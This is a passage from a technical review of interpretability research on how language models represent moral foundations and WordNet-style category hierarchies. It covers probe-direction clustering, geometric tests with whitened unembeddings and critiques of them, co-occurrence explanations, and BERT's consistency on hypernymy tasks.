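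The paper acknowledges this limit and claims only to have found no evidence for the split. The ranking is still somewhat informative, because a model that clearly followed the theory should have put the theory's split first in most layers. The split never ranked above fourth, and p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The same study also shows that a larger set can give a much lower p-value. It trained probes for 15 kinds of moral dilemma, each a conflict between two foundations. Pairs of directions for dilemmas that shared a foundation had an average cosine similarity of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for other pairs, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0001 for this difference.

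A human standard more detailed than a two-way split also helps. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the arrangement of emotions in two models' representations with people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing the words are. It did not use probe directions. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

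Evidence from more models also goes against the two moral groups. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto concept directions in 14 models from four families. They then measured how far apart the scores were for different foundations, excluding liberty. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But in 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was far from the other foundations. The models share much training text, so they are not 14 independent tests.

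This also casts doubt on the pattern that Reblitz-Richardson considers the most consistent in the trees. Care and sanctity were in the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But in the three layers for which the paper gives all the cosines, the cosine between care and sanctity is below the average for all pairs. Yu and colleagues also found both to be relatively isolated. The two may end up together because neither fits well anywhere else and the algorithm has to merge them with something.

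A mismatch is also not necessarily evidence against the models. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the two-group division was not stable across human cultures, so the theory could be at fault, just as some mismatches with WordNet reflect faults in WordNet.

### How stable is a probe direction?

Each moral probe had 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 sentences. Many planes can separate so few points perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't establish that a probe's direction is right. This matters little for classifying sentences, but the clustering depends entirely on the directions.

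Reblitz-Richardson measured stability with a bootstrap, training new probes on 32 pairs drawn at random with replacement from the original 32. Over 200 repetitions for each foundation and layer, the average cosine between the new directions and the original was 0.74 to 0.83 in layers 0 to 5, and 0.79 to 0.85 in the later layers. Reblitz-Richardson treated 0.8 as the threshold for a stable direction and relied mainly on the later layers.

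These figures probably overstate the stability, because every pair in a resample also helped to determine the original direction. Comparing directions computed from separate sets of examples is a harder test. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as honesty about an error and hiding it. They computed each direction as the difference between the average vectors for two sets of stories. With 8 stories on each side, the directions separated new stories well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But two directions computed for the same concept from different stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93.

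If random error shrinks with the number of examples in the usual way, these results imply a cosine of roughly 0.75 for 32 examples. This is only a rough guide, because the moral probes used different texts and a different method of finding directions. Errors of that size would leave the average of 0.26 well above zero, but they could easily change the tree. In layer 7, the three highest cosines were 0.329, 0.324 and 0.317. Random errors in a space of 2,048 dimensions could shift each by 0.01 or more, enough to change which foundations merge first.

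Directions also depend on the method used to find them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three kinds of linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow its system instructions or a conflicting user. Their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, yet the average absolute cosines between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. In the moral study, directions computed as differences between averages had a cosine of about 0.7 with the probe directions. The difference directions didn't produce the theory's two groups either, so that finding holds for both methods.

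Changing the dataset made a larger difference. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions for OLMo-2 7B from 30 short moral scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of about 0.41. The original direction for care was therefore closer, on average, to the original directions for other foundations than to the new direction for care.

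The positive cosines only weakly support the paper's claim of a successful replication, because five scenarios per foundation give very noisy directions and the moral component that the foundations share could make all the cosines positive. A better test would check whether the care direction from one dataset is closer to the care direction than to the fairness or loyalty direction from the other.

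### Larger sets of directions

With more concepts, the clusters become easier to test and interpret. Scherbakov and colleagues linked each direction in Qwen3-8B to its nearest neighbours and found 25 communities, which often cut across the 148 classes they had sorted the concepts into beforehand. One community contained correct code and valid syntax along with conscientiousness and reliability. In the 15 communities they examined closely, members of the same community also had directions similar to one another in a Llama and a Gemma model. For the community they named "cooperation and compromise", the average cosine was between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

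Some of this structure may come from a general contrast between good and bad. The strongest pattern across all the directions ran from concepts such as earning trust to concepts such as exploitation, and accounted for 23 to 25 percent of their squared length. A related direction separated favourable from unfavourable product reviews. Correct code and reliability may therefore be close partly because both are desirable. The same contrast could also explain some of what the six moral foundations share.

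Vocabulary may also influence the directions, since a classifier that saw only the words in the English stories could usually tell the two sides of a concept apart. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns and recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, so a few characteristic words can't explain most of the directions.

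Even with over a thousand concepts, the boundaries between clusters can be arbitrary. The direction for warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with empathy, 0.89 with emotional availability and 0.85 with care, and its similarity to other concepts continued to fall gradually. A clustering algorithm has to place a boundary somewhere in this series, even though there is no gap to mark one.

### What each design can reveal

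Clustering probe directions can uncover relations between categories that hardly affect the distances between ordinary vectors. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo-2 7B's vectors for the moral sentences directly, the best AMI with the six foundations was only 0.032. That result alone would have suggested that the model doesn't distinguish the foundations. Separate probes would have shown that it does, but not how the foundations relate to each other. Comparing the probes' directions makes it possible to test those relations.

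Features that dominate the distances, such as capitalisation in the earlier example with animals and tools, need not affect the comparison of directions. Differences between datasets can still affect it. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the six foundations together with the 15 dilemmas, the foundations formed a separate group, apparently because the dilemmas were written as short stories and the foundations as plain statements.

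Latent subclass learning is less protected against such features. The yes-or-no question restricts the probe to a category such as animals, but the entropy terms reward any clear division of that category, including by capitalisation. But the method can also find groups nobody thought to name, such as the one that joined small numbers with ordinals. Clustering probe directions can't do that, because each direction begins with a concept that the researcher chose.

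Both designs could test finer parts of WordNet than the supersenses. With latent subclass learning, a researcher could train a probe to tell animals from other nouns and check whether its subclasses match birds, fish and insects. This would test one level of the taxonomy, because the subclasses form a flat list. Clustering probe directions could produce a tree of many categories. He and colleagues already trained probes for 23 noun supersenses. There are 33,649 ways to choose five of them, so a permutation test of a proposed group of five would have ample power.

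Probes for nested categories will have similar directions whatever the model has learned, because they share positive examples. Every mammal, for instance, is also a positive example for the animal probe. If mammals made up half of the animals, directions computed as differences between averages would have a cosine of about 0.71 even with random vectors. Researchers could avoid this by training the probes for a category and its hypernym on different words.

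## Geometric tests of the WordNet hierarchy and the role of word co-occurrence

Shared training words make a category and its hypernym similar, which also complicates the test of a more exact prediction about WordNet. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) predicted that the step from the vector for "animal" to the vector for "bird" is at right angles to the animal vector, and reported this pattern across WordNet. Critics then found similar patterns for categories made of random words. Nava and Wyart later argued that the pattern can come from which words appear near each other in text.

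### A category as a vector

Park and colleagues look for a vector a that, when added to the last layer's output vector h, makes the next word more likely to name an animal and changes nothing else. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "cat", for example, since both are animals. The score of a token v is the dot product of h with the token's unembedding row w_v, so adding a to h changes that score by a · w_v.

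The odds stay the same only if the rows for "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with the animal vector. The same is true for any two animals and for any two words that are not animals. With a suitable choice of origin, the ideal animal vector therefore has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. Under this definition, a robin and an ostrich are animals to the same degree. Park and colleagues expect a trained model only to approximate this, with some scatter around the two values.

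They also fix the vector's length, so that each animal word's dot product with the vector equals the vector's squared length. Researchers can then subtract one category vector from another, and bird − mammal is the direction that makes birds more likely relative to mammals. The main theorem is about nested categories:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

The step from animal to bird, bird − animal, distinguishes birds from other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between birds and other animals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to that step. By similar arguments, the animal vector is perpendicular to bird − mammal, and each step down a branch is perpendicular to the step before it.

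Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, with animal at (3, 0), bird at (3, 2) and mammal at (3, −1). The steps from animal to bird and from animal to mammal are (0, 2) and (0, −1), both perpendicular to (3, 0). The cosine between bird and mammal is 0.61 because both contain the animal vector, so the theory also predicts that siblings are similar. Vectors get longer further down the tree, with a squared length of 9 for animal and 13 for bird. Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a triangular pyramid for four.

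### Why the angles need a choice of scale

A model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between its unembedding rows. Doubling one coordinate of every row and halving the same coordinate of every h would leave the dot products and the model's text unchanged, but the angles between rows would change. A claim about right angles therefore needs a rule for choosing the scale of each coordinate.

Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary freely to be perpendicular. A writer can change the sex of the person described without changing the language, for instance, so the direction from male to female should be perpendicular to the one from French to English. They call a scale with this property a causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the unembedding:

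g(v) = Cov(w)^(−1/2) (w_v − mean row)

Here Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the rows over the whole vocabulary. Applying the inverse rescaling to h preserves the dot products. Subtracting the mean row shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

When Park and colleagues centred the rows of Gemma's unembedding matrix without whitening them, the predicted right angles disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that the unwhitened unembedding gave no meaningful features. These results are practical reasons to whiten, but they don't settle whether whitening reveals the right angles or creates them.

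### Estimating the vectors from WordNet

For each synset, Park and colleagues collected the words of all the synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. They did not remove ambiguous words, so "dog" counts as an animal, a food (a frankfurter) and a person (a cad).

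They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

u = Cov_c⁻¹ μ_c, scaled to length 1

category vector = (u · μ_c) u

Here μ_c is the average of the whitened rows of the category's words, and Cov_c is their covariance. The formula favours directions along which the words have a high average and vary little. Using μ_c itself as the direction would be simpler, but the words vary more along it. Unlike a one-against-the-rest probe, the method uses no negative examples and relies on centring, which puts the average of the whole vocabulary at zero. Because 50 words are far too few to determine a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, Park and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler form.

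### What they found in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues first tested whether the vectors extend to new words. They estimated each vector from 70 percent of a category's words, then took the dot product of each remaining word with the vector and divided it by the vector's squared length. The result should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most synsets, the average was close to 1 for held-out members and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the rows among the tokens, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

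The result resembles the success of He and colleagues' probes on Pythia. Lexical leakage may inflate it too, because the word lists contain several forms of each word. Park and colleagues do not mention keeping these forms together when splitting the data.

The second test compared the categories' vectors with one another. As predicted, categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors. In the shuffled version, a category's vector still resembled those of its parent and grandparent, because their lists share words, but the vectors of siblings were nearly perpendicular. Similarity between siblings is therefore better evidence of structure in the model than similarity between parents and children.

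To test for right angles, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from parent to child. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random synset. The results were similar for verbs in Gemma and nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from plant to animal, scaled to length 1, to h. The log odds of an animal word over a plant word would rise by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile over a mammal would change by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for an individual pair, such as "lizard" and "horse", would often shift by a factor of three or more either way. This calculation also involves no text. It is a further measurement of the unembedding, since the change in log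 odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two rows.

### The objection from nonsense categories

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), an online post, ran Park and colleagues' code on emotions, such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of about 100 random words each. Both sets of plots looked much like those for animals, with apparent right angles, and the nonsense categories formed a simplex. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extended this challenge to Park and colleagues' results by replacing Gemma's unembedding with a random, untrained one. The animal categories still produced right angles and simplices.

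They attribute this to whitening, which makes almost all vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly perpendicular to one another. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make practically all its tokens perpendicular to one another, and any hierarchy, even an absurd one, would then pass the test.

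An example from Park and colleagues shows how. Take a child category {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent category that adds {France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and use the average of a category's words as its vector. Then

child · parent = 3 × (1/3 × 1/6) = 1/6

parent · parent = 6 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/6

The dot products child · parent and parent · parent are equal, so (child − parent) · parent is 0. The right angle comes entirely from the parent's list including the child's.

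Gemma has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But after whitening, the mean squared dot product between two randomly chosen tokens equals the number of dimensions, whatever the original rows were. A typical pair is therefore nearly perpendicular in any model, trained or not. Related words can still be strongly aligned because they make up only a small share of all pairs.

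The simplices are even easier to produce. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. The words group neatly at the corners because Park and colleagues, whose code the critics reused, plotted the same words they had used to estimate the vectors. When there are fewer words than dimensions, an estimator can bring almost any set of words together, just as a linear probe can fit random labels when it has few examples.

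### Which results the objection reaches

Park acknowledged in the comments on the post that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines. The second version added the shuffled rows and the random parents, which let readers tell which results also appear with random data.

| Result | With made-up categories or shuffled rows |
|---|---|
| Categories form a simplex | same result |
| Parent perpendicular to step, all words used | same result |
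| Parent perpendicular to step, separate samples of words | cosines of about −0.2 |
| Held-out words fit their category's vector | no fit |
| Siblings have similar vectors | nearly perpendicular |
| Adding the parent direction shifts the odds | not reported |

The objection therefore rules out the simplices and the original plots as evidence. But high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. If a and b are unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between a and b − a is −0.71. This is why the random parents gave values far from 0.

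The same point applies to the supposed right angles between opposites. Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the vector from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from a right angle. The theory also predicts a modest positive cosine between siblings such as joy and sadness, which are both emotions.

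The critics still worried about what this means for steering, which is adding a vector to push a model's output toward a concept. They had expected opposites to point in opposite directions, so that subtracting joy would produce sadness. In Park and colleagues' theory, one would instead add the difference sadness − joy, which doesn't require the two vectors to point in opposite directions.

Shared words explain the right angles better than high dimension does, and the results from shuffled rows partly support the critics on this point. When the parent's list included all the child's words, the cosines stayed near 0 even after shuffling. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each synset, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. With these samples, the shuffled cosines moved away from 0, while the real ones stayed close to it.

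The size of the shift follows from the sampling. Suppose a parent has 100 words and a child has 50 of them, all with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The samples contain 70 and 35 words and share about 24.5. Using averages again, child · parent is 24.5/(35 × 70), or 0.010, and parent · parent is 1/70, or 0.014. The dot products no longer match, so the cosine between the parent and the step is −0.24. This doesn't happen with real animal words because their vectors share a component that contributes about equally to both products, whichever words are sampled.

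So the controlled result shows that animal words share a component and that birds have about as much of it as animals in general. This doesn't establish a hierarchy, because a random half of the animals would pass the same test. Its average would differ from that of all animals only by noise, which is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The right angle is evidence that "animal" is a real category in the model, but not that "bird" is. The results on held-out words and the similarity of siblings are better evidence for the lower levels of the hierarchy.

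Using separate samples for a child and its parent also may not remove all the overlap from the real vectors. A child's sample may contain "dog" while its parent's contains "Dog", and these have similar rows in the real unembedding but unrelated ones after shuffling. Shuffling whole words, with all their forms together, would be a fairer control.

### Co-occurrence and distance in the tree

If the vectors do contain some of WordNet's structure, the next problem is where it came from. Nava and Wyart propose that it comes from how often words appear near each other. They counted how often pairs of nouns occurred within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared the result with chance:

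M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were independent. M is 0 at chance level and lies between −2 and 2. If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67.

After filtering the nouns and simplifying WordNet's graph to a tree, they found that the average M falls steeply with the number of links between two words. An exponential curve fits it well:

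f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

M averages about 0.57 for word pairs one link apart, which corresponds to 1.8 times the chance rate. It falls to 0.17, or 1.2 times chance, at two links and to almost 0 by four. The decline also appears among pairs whose lowest shared ancestor is at the same depth, so it isn't just an effect of more specific words having more specific ancestors.

These averages matter because word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate M. If M depends on distance in the tree, the dot products do too, and one can calculate the vectors' principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most.

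### Seven words worked through

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a tree in which organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The values of f for zero to four links are 1.967, 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014.

A pattern of seven numbers, one per word, is a component if replacing each number with a weighted sum of all seven multiplies the whole pattern by a constant. The weight for each pair of words is f at the distance between them, and the constant is the component's eigenvalue. The vectors vary more along components with larger eigenvalues.

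Start with 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the rest. The new number for bird is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and for fish it is −1.80. All the other words are equally far from bird and fish, so the two contributions cancel and they stay at 0. The split between bird and fish is thus a component with an eigenvalue of 1.80, and so is the split between flower and tree.

For the broader split, give plant 1, flower and tree 0.87 each, animal −1, bird and fish −0.87 each, and organism 0. The new number for plant is

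1.967 + 2(0.87)(0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.87)(0.048) = 2.71

The numbers for the other words also grow by a factor of about 2.71. The eigenvalue is higher than for bird and fish because plant, flower and tree are close together and reinforce one another, while the animals on the other side are too far away to cancel much of this. The full set is:

| Component | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
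| 1 | 3.47 | nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | plants from animals |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 5 | 1.73 | organism from the four most specific words |
| 6 | 1.20 | plant, bird and fish from animal, flower and tree |
| 7 | 1.06 | plant and animal from the other five |

Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits run from coarse to fine in any regular tree if f is positive and falls with distance. Only the exact numbers require f to be exponential. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the result applies to them approximately.

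M is the same for "bird, animal" as for "animal, bird", so a single pair doesn't show which word is more general. Generality appears only in a word's position relative to many others. The fifth component reflects it, and accounts for less of the variation in this tree than any of the splits between branches. This may help explain why probes detect that two words are related more easily than they detect which is the hypernym.

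### Tests on Word2Vec and Gemma

Real counts deviate from the average curve. A small deviation could easily mix the third, fourth and fifth components, whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. Nava and Wyart therefore compared groups of leading components instead of individual ones:

alignment(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

The columns of U_k are the first k components of the model's vectors, and the columns of V_k are the first k components the theory predicts. The alignment is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and it averages k/15 for random directions in a tree of 15 words.

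They sampled up to 5,000 of these 15-word trees for each of 21 root words, including organism and cognition. For both the Word2Vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding, the alignment was well above that for shuffled words. It also exceeded a stricter control, which kept the words of each tree but moved them to different positions. With seven-word trees, 144 roots qualified, and the alignment exceeded this control for most of them. A different curve, which falls as a power of the distance, also worked.

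Gemma's agreement with the theory is more surprising than Word2Vec's, and it is stronger evidence. Nava and Wyart calculated the Word2Vec vectors directly from the matrix M instead of training a network, so that test shows only that the average curve persists despite noise in the counts. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text, and its training did not require them to match a table of word pairs.

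In the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment was much weaker than in the unembedding, though still above both controls. The bare names used as input may not bring out much of what those layers represent. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses a different method to look for the hierarchy inside models.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of right angles, with separate samples of words, on vectors generated from f alone, without a language model. The cosines between parents and steps were again close to 0, though more scattered than in Gemma, and random parents again gave values far from 0. A table of average co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the pattern. But these vectors were generated using WordNet's own distances, so the hierarchy was built into them. The test shows that right angles follow if co-occurrence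 tracks the tree, and the evidence that it does comes from the Wikipedia counts.

A related argument applies to next-word prediction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied a matrix that records which words can follow which contexts. They argue that a model learns this matrix's main components during training, starting with the largest. In a small example with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the first component separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. The mathematics assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma has far fewer. Still, the argument suggests why a model that never counts word pairs could end up with a geometry like word2vec's.

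### What a statistical origin changes

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a model would need in order to change one concept without disturbing others. Co-occurrence also produces right angles, so finding them is not good evidence that the model organises its concepts for this purpose. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but that its usefulness doesn't cause it. Their results support the weaker claim that usefulness isn't needed to explain it. They did not follow a model through training, and their theory fits Gemma's internal layers poorly.

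A model can represent the hierarchy even if that structure comes from word co-occurrence. A language model learns from text, so whatever it represents about animals must have come from patterns in text. Co-occurrence also partly reflects meaning, since "bird" and "animal" appear together partly because writers know that birds are animals and write about them as animals.

It also doesn't mean that the model has only memorised which pairs of words go together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the months of the year, which form a circle in the vectors of both simple and large models. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia data, and the circle remained in 1,000-dimensional vectors. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", supplied enough information to put the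 months in order. Hierarchies may be robust in the same way, so a model might place "otter" among the mammals even if it never appeared near the word "mammal". Nava and Wyart did not try deleting such co-occurrences, which would be a useful test of their theory.

Karkada and colleagues also cite studies in which models use such geometry, for example to do arithmetic or decide where to break a line. A model can therefore use a structure that began as a by-product of word statistics.

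If static vectors contain much of the hierarchy, a successful probe of a large language model doesn't show that the model's layers contributed anything. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this reasoning to published claims that models represent places, dates, pain and emotions. For about 6,700 places, GloVe vectors averaged over the words in each name explained 47 percent of the variation in latitude and 53 percent in longitude, while Llama-2-7B's vectors explained 88 percent of both. Barenholtz then removed from Llama's vectors everything that a linear map could predict from the static ones. This removed a third or less of the vectors' variance, but the share of variation the probes explained fell from 88 percent to between 27 and 39 percent.

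Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish an internal picture of the world from associations between words, which leaves open whether models have such a picture. The comparisons with WordNet suggest the same. Word2vec came close to the contextual models in Aspillaga and colleagues' test of is-a pairs, and it rivalled modern models in Shani and colleagues' clusters. Word statistics were thus enough to produce most of the measured agreement with human categories, and the larger models added the rest.

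Researchers could find out what that margin consists of by testing concepts for which WordNet and co-occurrence differ. Nava and Wyart's curve describes averages, and individual pairs can fall far from it. "Dog" often appears near "leash", though the two are far apart in the tree. Whales are mammals, but texts about whales mention fish and the sea more often than cows. BERT's separate clusters for land, sea and flying animals suggest that its vectors reflect co-occurrence in such cases. If a newer model placed "whale" closer to "cow" than static vectors from the same training text do, it would have learned something about the taxonomy beyond co-occurrence.

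## Whether the model uses the structure that probes find

If a model placed "whale" near "cow", it would have learned something about the taxonomy, but it might not use this when it answers a question about whales. A probe or a clustering can only show that the information is present.

### Information with no effect

Suppose a word's vector has two numbers, and the second is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. A probe with weights (0, 1) and b = −0.5 identifies the animals perfectly. But if the later layers and the unembedding use only the first number, changing the second has no effect on the text the model produces. Similarly, in a real model, changing a vector along a direction that the later weight matrices reduce to almost nothing has almost no effect on the text.

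The model may also use only part of what a probe relies on. If both numbers record whether the word is an animal, but the later layers respond only to the first, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will split its weight evenly between the two numbers. Moving the vector one unit along the probe direction then changes the first number by 0.71, so the output changes even though the later layers ignore the second number.

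A model's vectors can contain information that the model does not use. Each layer adds to the vector without erasing it, so information that an early layer used can remain many layers later. In a related case, He and colleagues studied early training snapshots of Pythia whose vectors already encoded a subject's number, although the output did not yet reflect it.

Consistent behaviour and the effects of interventions on the vector are both evidence about whether a model uses the structure that a probe finds. If a model relies on a single category of birds, for example, it should apply that category however the question is worded.

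### Consistency in BERT

The best-known failure of consistency is BERT's performance on the fill-in-the-blank sentences of Ravichander and colleagues. BERT named the right category in both the singular and the plural for only 36.6 percent of the nouns, less than the 43.8 percent achieved by choosing the category name closest to the noun in word2vec. With only the noun and a blank, without "is a" or "are", BERT scored 30.6 percent on singulars and 39.8 percent on plurals. Adding the words that express the is-a relation raised these scores by 37 points in the singular but only about 4 in the plural.

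BERT did better, at 78.3 percent, on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "[noun] is a [category]". Ravichander and colleagues suspected that BERT was recalling sentences it had seen. The result fits this explanation, though these pairs are probably also more familiar.

A model can also fail because of how the question is worded. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) tested BERT on 863 nouns from 25 categories, using differently worded prompts. The table shows how often BERT's first guess, from its whole vocabulary, was the expected category.

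| Sentence | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A lemon is a type of ___ | 16.2 |
| A lemon is a ___ | 30.3 |
| My favorite ___ is a lemon | 35.7 |
| a ___, such as a lemon | 48.3 |
| A lemon is a ___. So is a lime. | 51.7 |

The last figure rises to 57.4 percent if one ignores answers that repeat the noun, such as "a lemon is a lemon". Because the nouns and the model are the same for every wording, a low score on one wording is weak evidence that BERT lacks the category and better evidence that it has no general procedure for retrieving it. Hanna and Mareček describe an earlier result by Ettinger that also supports this. BERT completed both "A hammer is a" and "A hammer is not a" with "hammer", "tool" and "weapon". A model that used the is-a relation to answer would not complete both sentences with "tool".

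### Does BERT treat is-a as transitive?

*Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* (Lin and Ng, 2022) tests whether BERT's IS-A judgments are transitive. For example, if BERT judges that a humanoid is an automaton and that an automaton is an artifact, it should also judge that a humanoid is an artifact. The test used 666 triples of WordNet senses, each with an example sentence. Lin and Ng report that when BERT gets the first two links right, it gets the third right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for third links overall.

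The answers came from a probe, however, and BERT itself never answered a question. The probe concatenates BERT's vectors for the two words and copies the label of the nearest pair in its training data, where

distance² from (A, C) to (A′, C′) = ‖A − A′‖² + ‖C − C′‖²

The first term also appears when the probe judges (A, B), and the second when it judges (B, C). If A's vector is similar to the vectors of specific words in the training pairs, and C's to those of general words, the probe will tend to accept all three pairs. This could raise the figure from 66.2 toward 82.4 percent without any inference of the third link from the other two.

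As Cao and colleagues object, the training data also contained indirect pairs, so the probe could learn from examples that is-a holds across several links. Lin and Ng split the data by triple and do not mention keeping the words in the training and test sets separate. General senses lie on many paths, so some probably appeared in both sets. The study is therefore poor evidence that BERT's vectors encode transitivity. Its main finding, that BERT is not fully consistent, is no better supported, because some of the errors may come from the crude probe rather than from BERT.

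### Properties along a chain

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, built a larger test of what models do with concepts. It has about 24,000 items covering 393 concepts, from a taxonomy they made from the knowledge bases DBpedia and Wikidata. There are three tasks:

- Given a named thing, such as the football club Inter Milan, choose the one of 21 others that belongs to the same concept. Peng and colleagues removed items that GloVe vectors could solve, so that word co-occurrence would be little help.
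- Judge whether a statement such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" is true. In a stricter version, the model must judge the property correctly for every concept in a chain, such as horse, mammal and animal.
- Choose the concept that fits a named thing in a given sentence, at the right level of the chain.

The table compares BERT without further training, the best result from fine-tuning six small models, and people, in percent.

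| Task | Chance | BERT | Best fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 4.8 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 79.5 |
| Property, single statement | 50.0 | 49.4 | 72.5 | 91.4 |
| Property, whole chain | 7.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 91.2 |
| Concept in context | 27.7 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 85.6 |

Peng and colleagues concluded from the chains that models recall the properties of individual concepts fairly well but hardly grasp how properties pass down a hierarchy. A rough calculation supports this. Random guessing would get 7.2 percent of chains right, the same as calling 3.8 coin tosses correctly, so a typical chain needs almost four correct judgements. Fine-tuned BERT was right about 68.1 percent of single statements. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.681^3.8, or 23 percent, of the chains right, and it got 23.2 percent. On the same assumption people would get 71 percent, but they got 91.2 percent.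 Someone who knows that mammals produce milk gets the statements about horses, mammals and animals right together, but BERT's errors on such statements seem to be independent. The comparison is approximate because there were only 102 chains, and their statements may have been easier for people than the rest.

BERT without training performed at chance on single statements but well above chance on chains. This can happen if a model gives the same answer to every statement in a chain, which is correct whenever the property holds for the whole chain. Consistent answers alone therefore don't prove that a model uses the structure either.

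After fine-tuning, most of the models' errors came from accepting false statements. For BERT, the share was 78 percent. BERT accepted more false statements when a Wikipedia article contained similar words. In the third task, when a thing had several possible chains, 71 percent of BERT's errors came from choosing the wrong level in the right chain. Counting some of these as errors is harsh. For "Dolly is running on the grassland", the correct answer is "animal" because nothing in the sentence indicates a mammal, but Dolly is also a mammal.

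### Where the old failures stand

Later models are much better at applying categories. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The property is invented, so a model can't have memorised the answer. Half of the 4,032 pairs combined a category with one of its members, and the rest combined a category with a non-member. Half of these non-members were chosen to be similar to the category, such as a bee for "bird" or a headlight for "vehicle".

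The models gave the right answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Most of the nouns were plural, the form that BERT had handled poorly. The models also usually answered "no" when the premise and the question named different invented properties, so they weren't simply answering "yes" whenever two words were related.

Similarity still influenced the answers. The probability of "yes" had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on human judgements. People show the same effect. In Sloman's 1998 experiments, which inspired the test, participants extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

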